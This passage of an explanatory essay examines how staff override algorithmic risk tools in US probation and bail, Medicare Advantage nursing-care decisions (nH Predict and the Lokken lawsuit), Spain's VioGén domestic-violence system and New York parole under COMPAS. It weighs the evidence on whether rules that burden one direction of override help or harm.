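The people whom officers moved to the high level were rearrested no more often than others with the same original level. Their rearrest rate should have been higher if the officers had spotted dangers that the tool missed.

In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) extended the analysis to 259,571 people assessed up to July 2017 and found the same pattern. Officers overrode 10.6 percent of the tool's risk levels, and about 99 percent of those overrides raised the level. Officers lowered the level for 33 of the roughly 22,000 people the tool rated high risk.

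The 2020 study also measured how much the overrides worsened prediction. It used the probability that a person who was later rearrested had a higher risk level than a person who wasn't, counting a tie as half. Levels assigned at random would score 0.5. Among people with overrides, the tool's original levels scored 0.67 and the officers' levels 0.56.

Closer supervision could explain part of this. Officers had 3.1 contacts a month with or about each person they moved from low to high, compared with 1.1 for each person left at low, and many more of those moved up received treatment. They may have been more dangerous, and the extra attention may have prevented rearrests. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall rearrest rate for people with overrides is 15 percent under both sets of levels, but the two rates have to match because they cover the same people. A better objection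 is that supervision would have had to offset the extra danger almost exactly at all three levels in the table, which would be quite a coincidence.

Much of the drop came from the agency's own policy, which advised officers to place people convicted of sex offences at the highest level pending a full assessment, and then to lower the level if it was safe to do so. For these overrides, the measure fell from 0.66 to 0.51, close to chance, because nearly everyone ended up in the same category. For overrides based on officers' own reasons, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.63. The agency has since told officers to wait for the background investigation before they assign a level.

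Raising someone's risk level can also be a way to get them treatment. In the 2016 figures, 81 percent of the low-risk people whose level officers raised because of a sex offence received treatment under contracts held by the probation office, compared with 10 percent of low-risk people without an override. An officer might reasonably want treatment for someone who is unlikely to be arrested again, although changing the risk level is a clumsy way to arrange it.

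### What the supervisors let through

These overrides needed a supervisor's approval, but supervisors still approved weak ones. More than half of the reasons officers wrote in the 2020 data involved things the tool had already counted. Drug and alcohol problems, for example, appeared in a quarter of the overrides. Other officers cited electronic monitoring or unpaid fines, which make a case more work but don't obviously make the person more dangerous.

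A supervisor may have little reason to refuse such a request because, like the person making it, she can expect more blame for leniency than for caution.

Requiring supervisor approval may also discourage the most useful overrides. In the 2016 study, officers lowered 20 people from moderate to low/moderate, and two of them (10 percent) were rearrested, a rate similar to that of people whom the tool had placed at that level. The sample is too small to prove much. But if officers can identify safe people and hardly ever lower their level, the system is supervising some of them too closely. The records don't show whether officers rarely wanted to lower a level, expected a refusal, or asked and were turned down.

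Despite their results, Cohen and colleagues would not ban overrides. They warn that officers who felt the tool had replaced their judgement might supervise low-risk people more closely anyway, or inflate the scores to get the level they wanted, much as some Polish clerks chose answers to get a particular profile. They want officers to use overrides sparingly. Developers of such tools have suggested limits from 2 or 3 percent to 10 percent of assessments, but Cohen and colleagues found no research that establishes the best rate.

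### Bail judges who did worse than the tool

The strongest case for making overrides harder comes from a study of judges who could override an algorithm for any reason, without anyone's approval. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant. Judges detained 12 percent of the people it recommended releasing and released 54 percent of those it recommended detaining.

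The same city also required pretrial officers, who prepared the reports that judges read, to get a supervisor's approval before advising a judge to depart from the tool, which they could do only in certain situations. Officers did this in about 8 percent of cases, nearly always to recommend detention, whereas nearly half of the judges' own overrides were lenient. The approval rule may not explain this difference, because officers and judges have different jobs, but the officers' overrides closely resemble those in federal probation.

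To evaluate the overrides, Angelova and colleagues had to separate the judges' skill from their leniency. A judge who releases more people will see more of them miss court or get arrested, even if she ranks their risks perfectly. So they compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate. If she released 80 percent of defendants, they compared her with a tool that released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores.

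Judges had detained some of those low-scoring people, and nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to the judges on a shift more or less at random, so comparing judges can provide an estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some judges release 85 percent of the low-scoring group and 14.5 percent of those released misbehave, while other judges release 95 percent and 15.5 percent misbehave. Since the judges had similar defendants, the difference comes from the extra people released. If the trend continues, the misbehavior rate would be 16 percent with everyone in the group released. That is the tool's estimated result. A judge with the same overall release rate whose defendants misbehave 18 percent of the time has done 2 points worse.

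On average, defendants' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the tool, an increase of about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70 percent did worse than if they had chosen their overrides at random. Angelova and colleagues kept the 90 percent figure when the *Review of Economic Studies* published the paper in 2025.

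The result depends heavily on extending the trend to people whom judges detained. Without that step, the share of judges who did worse could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent, depending on whether all or none of the detained people would have behaved if released. The extension is fairly short, though, because many judges release nearly everyone with a low score. Other ways of fitting the trend also gave similar results.

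The law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones. It is therefore less likely that the judges were pursuing some other goal. This makes the finding more convincing than the one from probation, where a higher level can also be a way to get someone treatment.

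Hotline workers corrected their tool while most judges made theirs worse, but the two findings may not be directly comparable. In a 2022 draft, Angelova and colleagues noted that the hotline study could not measure how much discretion changed the accuracy of decisions. The tasks also differed. A hotline worker could see a family's long record and notice that its score looked far too low. The judges' tool was working properly, and to improve on it they had to predict how strangers would behave. An agency might therefore want to make it easy for staff to report bad data, even if it has good reason to be wary of their hunches.

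### What the better judges did

The 10 percent of judges who beat the tool overrode it about as often as the other judges, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups also had similar political affiliations and years of experience, but the judges who beat the tool were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The better judges seem to have made better use of information the tool lacked. In a survey, they put far more weight on mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay. The weaker judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race, and too much on facts that predicted little, such as an address in another state. They also demanded money more often, while the better judges more often set conditions such as drug treatment or counselling. The better judges were fairer as well as more accurate, with a smaller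 gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk.

The weaker judges also account for the finding, cited by Albright, that judges become harsher after an unrelated arrest for a violent crime. They detained more low-risk defendants after hearing such a case. Their release rate was down about 12 percentage points two work periods later, according to a graph in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary by NBER, the US research organisation that issued the working paper. The better judges' release rate showed no such drop.

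These findings support some restraint on overrides, but they don't show that an approval rule would help. That depends on whether the rule stops wrong overrides more often than right ones. The two groups overrode the tool at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants, so a limit on the number of overrides would affect both. A supervisor would have to judge the reasons, and probation supervisors approved many overrides whose reasons only repeated what the tool had already counted.

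Exempting the best judges from such a rule would be attractive if a court could identify them. Angelova and colleagues estimate that about one judge in ten beats the tool, but they report that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify those judges reliably, even with more than three years of cases.

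## US health insurance: staff measured against a predicted length of stay

Federal probation officers and hotline workers needed approval for each override. naviHealth, a company that manages nursing-home care for American health insurers, instead reportedly set its staff a target for how closely their patients' stays, taken together, had to match a computer's predictions. Employees who missed the target risked discipline even if the extra days were justified.

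Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. By 2023 more than 31 million of them were in Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run with public money. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news site, investigated how these insurers decide when to stop paying for nursing care after a hospital stay. Their first story, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, explains why insurers wanted to predict how long patients would need care. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after three days in hospital, and for decades nursing homes had raised their profits by keeping patients as long as possible. An insurer that relied on the home's judgment would probably pay for many unnecessary days.

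naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of 6 million earlier patients. It then estimates how long she will stay and gives a target discharge date. That estimate is only a prediction. It becomes a recommendation when managers expect staff to end the stay on that date.

In 2019 the tool predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. On the 17th day her insurer stopped paying, although her medical notes showed that she couldn't dress, go to the bathroom or push a walker without help. More than a year later a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment. One case doesn't show how accurate the tool is on average, and naviHealth had published no study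 of its performance.

### A target for the total

UnitedHealth Group, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. According to STAT (2023), employees complained internally the following year that superiors were rejecting attempts to override the algorithm and pay for longer stays. Some of the patients still needed daily infusions to treat infections.

STAT later reported that naviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3 percent of the days the algorithm projected, and then within 1 percent, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT’s ‘Denied by AI’ series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). In its summary of the series on the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* page, STAT describes the 1 percent figure as an overall target and says employees had to keep almost exactly to the predictions or risk being fired.

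Suppose a case manager has 30 patients, the tool predicts 20 days for each, and she must keep their average stay within 1 percent of the prediction. The predictions add up to 600 days, so she can allow 6 extra days among all 30 patients. One patient with an infection who needs another week would put her over the limit. Under the earlier 3 percent target, she would have had 18 extra days, enough for two such patients, with four days left to share among the other 28.

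An override form takes a case manager five minutes, whether it is her first or her thirtieth. Under a target, each extra day she gives one patient leaves fewer for the rest, even if she has a good reason for it. If she gives one man five more days, she has one day left for the other 29 patients, and she can gain more only by sending somebody home early. Whether a woman gets the extra week she needs may therefore depend on who else is on the case manager's list.

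Allowing an extra day carries almost no risk for the case manager at first, but she may lose her job over one once her allowance has run out. A supervisor can at least assess a written reason, whereas the average only shows how many days she allowed.

A 1 percent target is also very tight for one person's caseload. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predictions are right on average but individual stays vary around them in a bell curve with a standard deviation of six days. The average for 30 patients would then have a standard deviation of about 1.1 days, more than five times the 0.2 days the target permits. A case manager who gave every patient exactly the right number of days would overshoot the target by chance about 43 percent of the time, and would land within 1 percent of the predicted average, above or below, only about one time in seven.

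For 45,000 patients, the same variation would shift the average by only about 0.03 days. A 1 percent target might therefore be a reasonable check on a large company's total, even though whether an individual employee meets it could depend almost entirely on chance.

The target would also make the tool look accurate. If case managers end stays on the predicted day, the actual stays will match the predictions even if many patients go home too early.

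### "A guide"

The company has consistently replied that nH Predict guides care and does not decide coverage. In KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, for example, a naviHealth spokesperson said the tool helps patients and nursing homes plan care.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the staff's roles in more detail. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, work for naviHealth, 1,500 of them with patients already in a facility. Coordinators may approve more days but may not deny them. If a coordinator can't establish that the care is medically necessary, she refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, the physicians who alone can deny coverage. The company says the directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without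 relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to plan for discharge and to help choose when to review a case.

A nurse can extend a stay on her own authority, but only a physician can end payment. These formal rules are almost the reverse of requiring staff to justify overriding an algorithm but not following it. A target for coordinators would undo much of that protection, because approving another week would count against a coordinator's allowance, while referring the case to a physician who then ended payment would not.

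The company's reply and STAT's reporting could both be largely true. Physicians might make every denial using Medicare's criteria, while the prediction influenced which patients' files they received and when.

Walter's records are harder to reconcile with the company's account. Two days before her insurer's denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. However, her insurer was a different company, Security Health Plan, and her case dates from June 2019, the month before naviHealth began this work for UnitedHealth's plans.

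### The Lokken lawsuit

In November 2023 patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter (2026) recounts in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that UnitedHealth's plan covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died.

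The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict in place of physicians. They also allege, in the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), that the company evaluated coordinators directly on how closely they followed the tool's outputs, and disciplined or fired employees who deviated. The court has not decided whether any of this is true.

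Potter explains that the complaint bases nH Predict's often-quoted "90 percent error rate" on the share of denials that were reversed when patients appealed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The 18 reversals are troubling, but we can't infer much from them about the 9,980 denials that weren't appealed, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

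The other figure comes from a Senate investigation published in October 2024. According to the plaintiffs, it found that UnitedHealth denied 8.7 percent of claims for care after a hospital stay in 2019 and 22.7 percent in 2022. naviHealth took over the reviews and introduced its tool at the same time, so either change could explain the rise. UnitedHealth also points out that the Senate report covered other tools. The figures also predate the 1 percent target, which Potter says naviHealth set for 2023.

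In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. He let two contract claims continue, which depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. A target for staff would not break that promise by itself. But if coordinators couldn't depart from the prediction, the plaintiffs have a better argument that the tool was making those decisions.

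UnitedHealth offered to hand over the criteria it used to evaluate medical directors, along with documents showing that their pay didn't depend on how many requests they denied. It resisted releasing coordinators' performance measures, arguing that they were irrelevant because coordinators can't deny care. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins disagreed and ordered the company to produce records of how it had evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 9 March 2026). She left the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions for later in the case.

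The company said it couldn't collect nearly nine years of records in time, and the judge moved the deadline from 30 March to 29 April, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. She later granted another short extension.

This disclosure has not yet made any document about staff targets public, so the evidence for the 1 percent figure is still STAT's reporting. The personnel files may not settle the matter either. UnitedHealth told the court that they do not include managers' notes and may not include informal reprimands.

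By August 2026 the two sides were arguing about damages. The plaintiffs say members overpaid for their insurance because they didn't get the human review they were promised. UnitedHealth wants to add a "filed-rate" defence, which generally bars damages based on prices that regulators have approved. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) argues that the company is raising this defence more than a year too late. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek permission to sue on behalf of all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

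### Laws that require a clinician to deny care

Some states regulate the denial itself. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, and that person must consider the patient's own history and circumstances.

Such a law imposes the burden when the outcome is harmful, whatever the tool predicted. Suppose the tool predicts 20 days. A clinician has to make the decision to stop paying on day 20, even though it follows the prediction. If a nurse allows 27 days, the law doesn't require a clinician to approve the extra week. If the tool had predicted 40 days, the insurer would still need a clinician to stop payment on day 20. The Home Office did the opposite when it required approval for moving someone off an ankle tag but not for keeping them on it.

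This kind of law makes sense if wrongly denying care does more harm than covering a week of unnecessary care. That seems true for a patient who can't get to the bathroom alone, although someone has to pay for the unnecessary weeks. But California's law probably does little for people like Lokken, because the Medicare Act overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans.

A clinician can also sign a denial without reviewing it. Potter reports that a complaint against another insurer, Cigna, alleges that its doctors used a system called PxDx to deny claims in batches at about one a second, too fast to read a patient's file. Cigna is contesting the complaint. If the allegation is true, a law that required only a doctor's signature would not have prevented these denials.

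UnitedHealth says its medical directors review each patient's clinical information individually, while the plaintiffs say there was no legitimate individual review. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents patients in Wisconsin, told KFF Health News that in all her cases the patient's medical staff disagreed with the denial. But she sees only people who contest a denial, and a nursing home's staff may have a financial interest in a longer stay.

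According to Potter, Medicare Advantage plans denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023. Patients appealed about 12 percent of those denials, and more than 80 percent of the appeals succeeded. That is a poor record for decisions clinicians are supposed to consider carefully, although some appeals may have succeeded because the patient's doctor sent better paperwork the second time.

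An outside reviewer may not overturn a wrongful denial either. In 2020 nH Predict estimated that Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg, would need 15 days in a nursing home, according to records that STAT obtained. Her doctor had told her to keep weight off the leg for at least six weeks. UnitedHealth's plan stopped paying a couple of days after the predicted date, while staff still had to move her with a hoist. The insurer rejected her first appeal and an outside review organisation rejected the second. She stayed for nearly three months and ran up a bill of almost $40,000 before a judge ordered the insurer to pay in full.

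A regulator could test whether clinicians merely sign off on denials by having other physicians review a random sample without seeing the prediction or the first decision. It would also help to know how often medical directors approve further care in the cases that coordinators refer to them. If they almost never do, either the coordinators are very good at identifying patients who no longer need care or the physicians' review adds very little.

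## Rules that burden one direction only: Spanish police and New York parole

California requires a clinician to approve a denial of care, whatever a tool predicted. Rules in Spain and New York State do depend on a tool's output, but they restrict disagreement with it in only one direction. Spanish police may raise but not lower the level of danger that software assigns to a woman who has reported her partner. New York's parole board must give an extra explanation if it keeps someone in prison despite low risk scores, but not if it releases someone despite high ones.

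Each rule treats one mistake as worse than the other. Spain is more worried about leaving a woman without protection, and New York about keeping someone in prison who could safely go home. (The Home Office's approval rule for taking people off ankle tags has the same shape, with leniency as the mistake to avoid.)

### A level that police can only raise

Spain's interior ministry launched its risk assessment system, VioGén, in July 2007. By January 2025 it had covered more than 831,500 women and 7.1 million assessments, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which sets out the current rules. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer interviews her, checks the information against other sources where possible and fills in a form, marking each risk indicator as present, absent or unknown. The software then combines the answers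 into a risk level.

The level determines how much protection the woman gets, because police must immediately apply the measures set for that level. In practice, the level is therefore a recommendation as well as a prediction.

Once the software has assigned a level, the instruction lets the officer raise it if she thinks the woman needs more protection, but not lower it. An earlier version had the same restriction, according to a research poster by Martinez, Garcia and colleagues. The police moved to a new platform, VioGén-2, in October 2024 (Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory, 2025), and the new instruction took effect at the end of June 2025. It abolished the lowest of the five levels, "not appreciated", partly because some women at that level had later suffered attacks, a few of them potentially serious. The levels are now low, medium, high and extreme.

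The instruction also says the officer makes the final decision, whether or not she agrees with the system. But she can override the system only if she thinks the level is too low.

Even then, she must base the change on signs that the form's indicators don't reflect. Suppose the officer marks controlling behaviour as present on the form and the software still returns "low". She may think the software gives it too little weight, but on a strict reading she can't raise the level for that reason, because the form has already counted it. This condition would have excluded more than half of the reasons that American probation officers wrote for their overrides. It prevents double counting, but it also prevents an officer from correcting a badly chosen weight. She would struggle to identify one anyway, since the ministry had not published the weights when *Sistemas algorítmicos y prevención de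 la violencia contra las mujeres* (García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez, 2023) examined the system.

An officer who thinks a level is too high has some indirect options. She can fill in the form again until the police send their report to the court, which they must do within 72 hours. The ministry allows this so that officers can replace "unknown" answers with better information, but an officer could also use it to reconsider a doubtful "yes", much as some Polish clerks adjusted their answers. Later assessments can also lower the level. She can close a low-risk case with no court measures in force if she judges that the conditions for another attack are absent. Before closing it, she must have contacted the woman at least once and reassessed the risk, and she must record both.

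### Keeping the level in 95 percent of cases

From 2018, the research group Eticas offered the ministry a free internal audit several times, but the ministry never accepted. Eticas then audited VioGén externally with the Ana Bella Foundation. In *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, Eticas reports that officers kept the assigned level in 95 percent of cases and concludes that the algorithm was making the decision. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez similarly write that VioGén works in practice like a fully automated system, because officers seldom change the result.

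The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, is more cautious in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It says such high agreement may reflect trust in the tool but also raises questions about whether officers are exercising independent judgement.

The ban on lowering makes the figure still harder to interpret. Suppose officers assess 1,000 women and think the software's risk level is too low for 50 of them and too high for 100. They raise the 50 but have to leave the 100 unchanged. The records then show 95 percent agreement, although the officers disagreed with the software in 15 percent of cases. As in Poland, officers who barely reviewed the software's results could also produce the same rate.

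The ban may not prevent many reductions, though. US federal probation officers could lower a risk level with a supervisor's approval, but hardly ever did. If Spanish police are similarly cautious, they would rarely lower a level even if the ministry allowed it. Their low rate of increases is more surprising. American officers raised the level in about 10 percent of assessments, roughly twice the Spanish rate, although the two tools and jobs are too different for the comparison to prove much.

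The provisions that let Spanish officers raise a risk level don't require a written reason or a supervisor's approval, but raising it creates other work. Police must reassess a woman at extreme risk within 72 hours, at high risk within 7 days and at medium risk within 30. At low risk they have 60 days if court measures are in force and 90 if not. Over 90 days, moving a woman from low to medium can mean three reassessments instead of one, and moving her to high means about thirteen. If the officer's unit can't provide all the measures required, the officer must tell someone who can assign the resources and must record this in the system. Police must also notify the judge and prosecutor after a follow-up assessment, but only if the level has gone up.

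The EDPS suggests that staff also leave a system's output alone because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to have been right. That fear seems less likely to stop Spanish officers from raising a risk level, because almost nobody can show that an increase was unnecessary. As García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez point out, if a woman rated at extreme risk isn't attacked, the prediction may have been wrong or the protection may have worked.

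Officers may also keep a low level because they believe it. The form and the officer depend largely on the same interview. If a woman in shock doesn't mention that her husband has threatened to kill her, the officer won't know about the threat and the software won't count it. More than 80 percent of the women Eticas interviewed reported problems with the questionnaire. Letting officers raise the level doesn't help if they have no reason to think it is wrong.

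### When a woman at low risk is killed

Eticas counts 71 women killed between 2003 and 2021 who had reported their abuser but had not received a risk level that brought police protection. The count starts four years before VioGén did, so some of these women may never have had a VioGén score. It also doesn't show how accurate the system is, because most women who report violence get a low level. Eticas says only one in seven women who went to the police in 2021 received protection.

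Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 women receive protection and 5 in every 10,000 of them are killed, while 600,000 receive none and 1 in every 10,000 of them is killed. Fifty women would die in the first group and 60 in the second. More than half of the deaths would be among women the system had rated as safer, even though it had correctly identified the group at five times the risk.

Many women assigned low risk levels may also have been at low risk of what VioGén was designed to predict. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez explain that the original form estimated the chance of another violent incident, not of murder. A national team that reviewed killings by partners and former partners found that murder and less serious violence are associated with different factors. In 2019 the ministry therefore added a second scale for lethal risk. An officer who accepted the earlier result might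 have been right that a man was unlikely to hit his wife again but missed signs that he might kill her.

Under the Ministerio del Interior's current instruction, a specialist central unit files a report on each killing or attempted killing as soon as it can. After a killing, only VioGén's central administrators, not the local police, may close the case if it is already in the system or enter it if it isn't. The case record should show the original answers and whether anyone raised the risk level, which would help investigators see whether the answers or the formula were at fault. It won't show why an officer left a low level unchanged, because nothing required her to record a reason.

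Spain's National Court has also held the state responsible for a mistaken risk calculation, ordering the interior ministry to pay compensation on 30 September 2020, according to Estévez Mendoza in *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres*. A woman who had reported the violence was murdered after the system failed to detect how much danger she was in.

Such a claim is against the administration rather than the officer. The statute doesn't require proof of negligence, although Molina Sánchez (2026), in *Violencia de género y omisión administrativa*, notes that courts have sometimes required it indirectly. A court can therefore rule that the state owes money without deciding whether the officer should have raised the level. Causation is harder for the family to prove, because somebody else committed the murder and nobody can be sure that more protection would have prevented it.

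Molina Sánchez proposes compensating people for a lost chance, as Spanish courts already do in medical cases. The state would pay nothing if there was less than a 10 percent chance that proper protection would have prevented the harm, the full amount if the chance was above 75 percent, and a proportional amount in between. For example, if a court valued the full loss at €200,000 and found a 40 percent chance that the right level of protection would have saved the woman, the state would owe her family €80,000.

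She also argues that the administration should have to show that the level was correct and that police carried out the measures, since it holds the records and the victim usually knows only the level. This would amount to a duty to justify accepting a low level, but the duty would fall on the ministry, and only after someone had been hurt, so it might not influence an officer deciding whether to raise a level.

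### New York's extra reason for refusing parole

New York's parole board interviews people who have served their minimum sentence and decides whether to release them. As the court explains in *Matter of Hawthorne v. Stanford*, a 2011 law required the board to use an instrument that measures rehabilitation and the likelihood of success on parole, and the board uses COMPAS. This commercial risk assessment has separate scales for matters such as history of violence, criminal involvement and misconduct in prison.

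New York State's 2017 rule, *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 9 § 8002.2*, requires the parole board to be guided by risk scores. If the board departs from the scores when it denies release, it must name any scale it departed from and give an "individualized reason". The next section, *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 9 § 8002.3*, already requires detailed reasons, specific to the person, for every denial. If the board grants release, that section requires it only to set conditions.

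| COMPAS scores | Board grants release | Board denies release |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Sets conditions | Gives detailed reasons, names each scale it departs from and explains why |
| High risk | Sets conditions | Gives detailed reasons |

Most of the board's duty to explain therefore depends on the outcome, as in California's insurance law. The score adds to that duty only when the board refuses parole to someone COMPAS rates as low risk. A board that follows high scores and keeps someone in prison still has to explain itself, unlike a Spanish officer who accepts a low risk level.

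### Yvette Green's case

In *Green v Towns* (2024), a judge enforced the rule. Yvette Green was serving 25 years to life for the murder of her younger sister, a child in her care. Green's boyfriend had directly caused the girl's injuries, and Green had failed to protect her. At Green's interview in July 2022, a commissioner told her it was good to see that she had a number of low scores. A week later the board refused parole. Its decision acknowledged the low scores, "which this panel departs from, particularly felony violence, arrest and criminal involvement", but didn't explain why it departed from them.

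The Supreme Court, New York County, a trial court, set the decision aside in May 2024. COMPAS had rated Green low for criminal involvement, history of violence and prison misconduct. The board told the court that it had departed from the scores because Green lacked judgement and compassion and had singled out one child for abuse and neglect. Justice Leslie Stroth held that the board had not specified which scale it was departing from or given an individual reason for doing so, and had relied solely on the seriousness of the crime.

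The board came fairly close to naming a scale, since "criminal involvement" is one. Its main failure was that it didn't explain why the low score was wrong. But the judge also faulted it for ignoring Green's programmes, release plans and expressions of remorse, so the case doesn't show that a missing COMPAS reason would have been enough to overturn the denial.

Green did not win her release either. The court ordered a new hearing, at which the board had to either grant parole or specify all the factors it relied on and each scale it departed from, with an individual reason for each departure. George Hill, whom the board had refused parole in January 2019, asked the New York courts for nearly the same order. Such an order lists what a valid refusal must contain, so a board determined to refuse can write a better decision the second time.

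The judge also noted that the board had released Green's boyfriend in August 2023. The regulation didn't require the board to explain that release, so Green could not easily compare its reasons for releasing him with its reasons for keeping her in prison.

### When is a refusal a departure?

The extra duty applies only if the refusal departs from the scores, and the board can argue that many refusals don't. COMPAS estimates what someone is likely to do after release, not whether 25 years is enough punishment for killing a child. A board might accept that a woman is low risk and refuse her anyway because the crime was so serious. It would have no scale to name because it hasn't disagreed with any, and if forced to pick one, it might just invent a disagreement.

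This is a reasonable reading of the words, but it would leave the rule with little force. Many people who apply for parole after long sentences have committed terrible crimes, and the seriousness of a crime never changes. If the board could always cite that seriousness, it would rarely have to explain anything more when a score was low.

*Green v Towns* limits this route, citing an appeals court ruling that the board may not deny parole solely because of the seriousness of the offence. In *Cobaugh vs. New York State Board of Parole* (2025), the Supreme Court, New York County found that a refusal had broken the required procedures, including section 8002.2, because the interview and decision focused almost exclusively on the crime. But the board can add another reason, such as a lack of remorse or insight. Courts require it to give detailed reasons, though not to discuss every factor or give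 each one equal weight.

The board can also leave it unclear whether it is departing from the scores. In another New York case, a man who had served about 21 years complained that the board never said whether it was departing from his low scores, although some of its language suggested that it was. If a refusal is vague about this, the applicant first has to persuade a judge that the rule applies to him. A different petitioner who lost his case asked the courts to reconsider, saying that the judge had overlooked his argument about the COMPAS rule.

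So the board can probably satisfy the rule with stock wording. It could say that it accepts the scores but that release would be wrong given the crime and the applicant's limited insight, or it could name the violence scale and briefly describe the crime. The description would look more specific to the applicant, but it might not explain why the assessment got the person's future risk wrong. A judge who reads it as closely as Justice Stroth read Green's refusal might reject it.

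Getting a judge to read it takes a long time. An applicant must appeal within the parole system before going to court, and *Chapter 32 Parole* (2025) of the Jailhouse Lawyer's Manual warns that courts apply an "extremely tough test" to parole decisions. Green won her case more than 21 months after she was refused parole. For the man who had served 21 years, the board had set the next hearing 24 months away. An applicant with that wait and a court case as slow as Green's would get a new hearing only two or three months early.

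That weakens the rule as a deterrent. The board has to write only a few sentences up front, and most of the pressure to write good ones comes from the chance that a judge will overturn the decision. If few applicants can find a lawyer or pursue a case for two years, the board risks little by using a stock phrase.

The cases don't show how often the rule changes a decision. A rise in the overall release rate after 2017 wouldn't show it either, since the board might have become more lenient for other reasons. A better test would copy Albright's approach in Kentucky and compare changes in release rates for people with low and high scores. The rule adds a duty only for people with low scores, so if it works, their release rate should have risen more. A change to the parole regulations proposed in 2025 probably wouldn't complicate later comparisons, because the notice quoted by the Correctional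 Association of New York (2025) covers people who committed their crimes as minors and doesn't list the COMPAS rule.

### When to burden one direction

Burdening one direction makes sense when one mistake does far more harm than the other. Suppose leaving a woman in danger without protection is 20 times as bad as protecting a woman who doesn't need it. Lowering risk levels would then do more good than harm only if officers were right more than 95 percent of the time. Few people can predict violence that well from an interview, so a ban on lowering would prevent few good decisions.

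By the same numbers, though, raising a level prevents 20 units of harm if she is right and causes 1 if she is wrong, so she should raise it if there is even a 5 percent chance that it is too low. The ministry's ranking of the two mistakes supports a ban on lowering levels, but it therefore also implies that officers should raise them on fairly slim suspicions, which the rule does not require.

This is why a falsely low level can go uncorrected under a rule designed to protect women. Suppose VioGén rates 100 women too low. Officers correct 20 of these mistakes, but if they were free to lower levels, they would also wrongly lower the levels of 10 other women. The ban prevents those 10 mistakes but does nothing about the 80 that officers didn't correct. To address those, the ministry would have to make it harder to accept a low level, for instance by requiring a reason or a second opinion.

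Eticas makes a similar recommendation, that officers add a professional justification to the score. VioGén has averaged about 400,000 assessments a year. If each written reason took five minutes, the total would be about 34,000 hours a year, or roughly an hour for each of the system's 31,352 police users. That seems manageable, though officers might soon settle on a stock phrase, as a parole board can. Requiring a reason only for low risk levels would take less time and would apply the requirement where a mistake is more dangerous.

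The 20-to-1 ratio can't stay the same as officers raise more levels. Needless protection takes officers away from other people they could be protecting, so it does more harm as units run short. A raised level may also affect the accused man, because judges can consult VioGén when they decide on protection orders or detention before trial. If officers raised the level whenever they saw a 5 percent chance that it was too low, a "high" rating might soon be of little use in identifying the most serious cases.

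The ministry could also build its view of which mistake is worse into the software by setting lower cut-offs for the higher levels. If it has already done so, and officers share its view, a ban on lowering is unnecessary, because an officer would lower a level only when she had very strong evidence. The ban is easier to defend if some officers don't share the ministry's view or are poor judges of danger. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez write that Spanish police relied on their "nose" before VioGén. An officer who tends to disbelieve women can do less damage if he can't lower the level, although he can still record a threat as absent.

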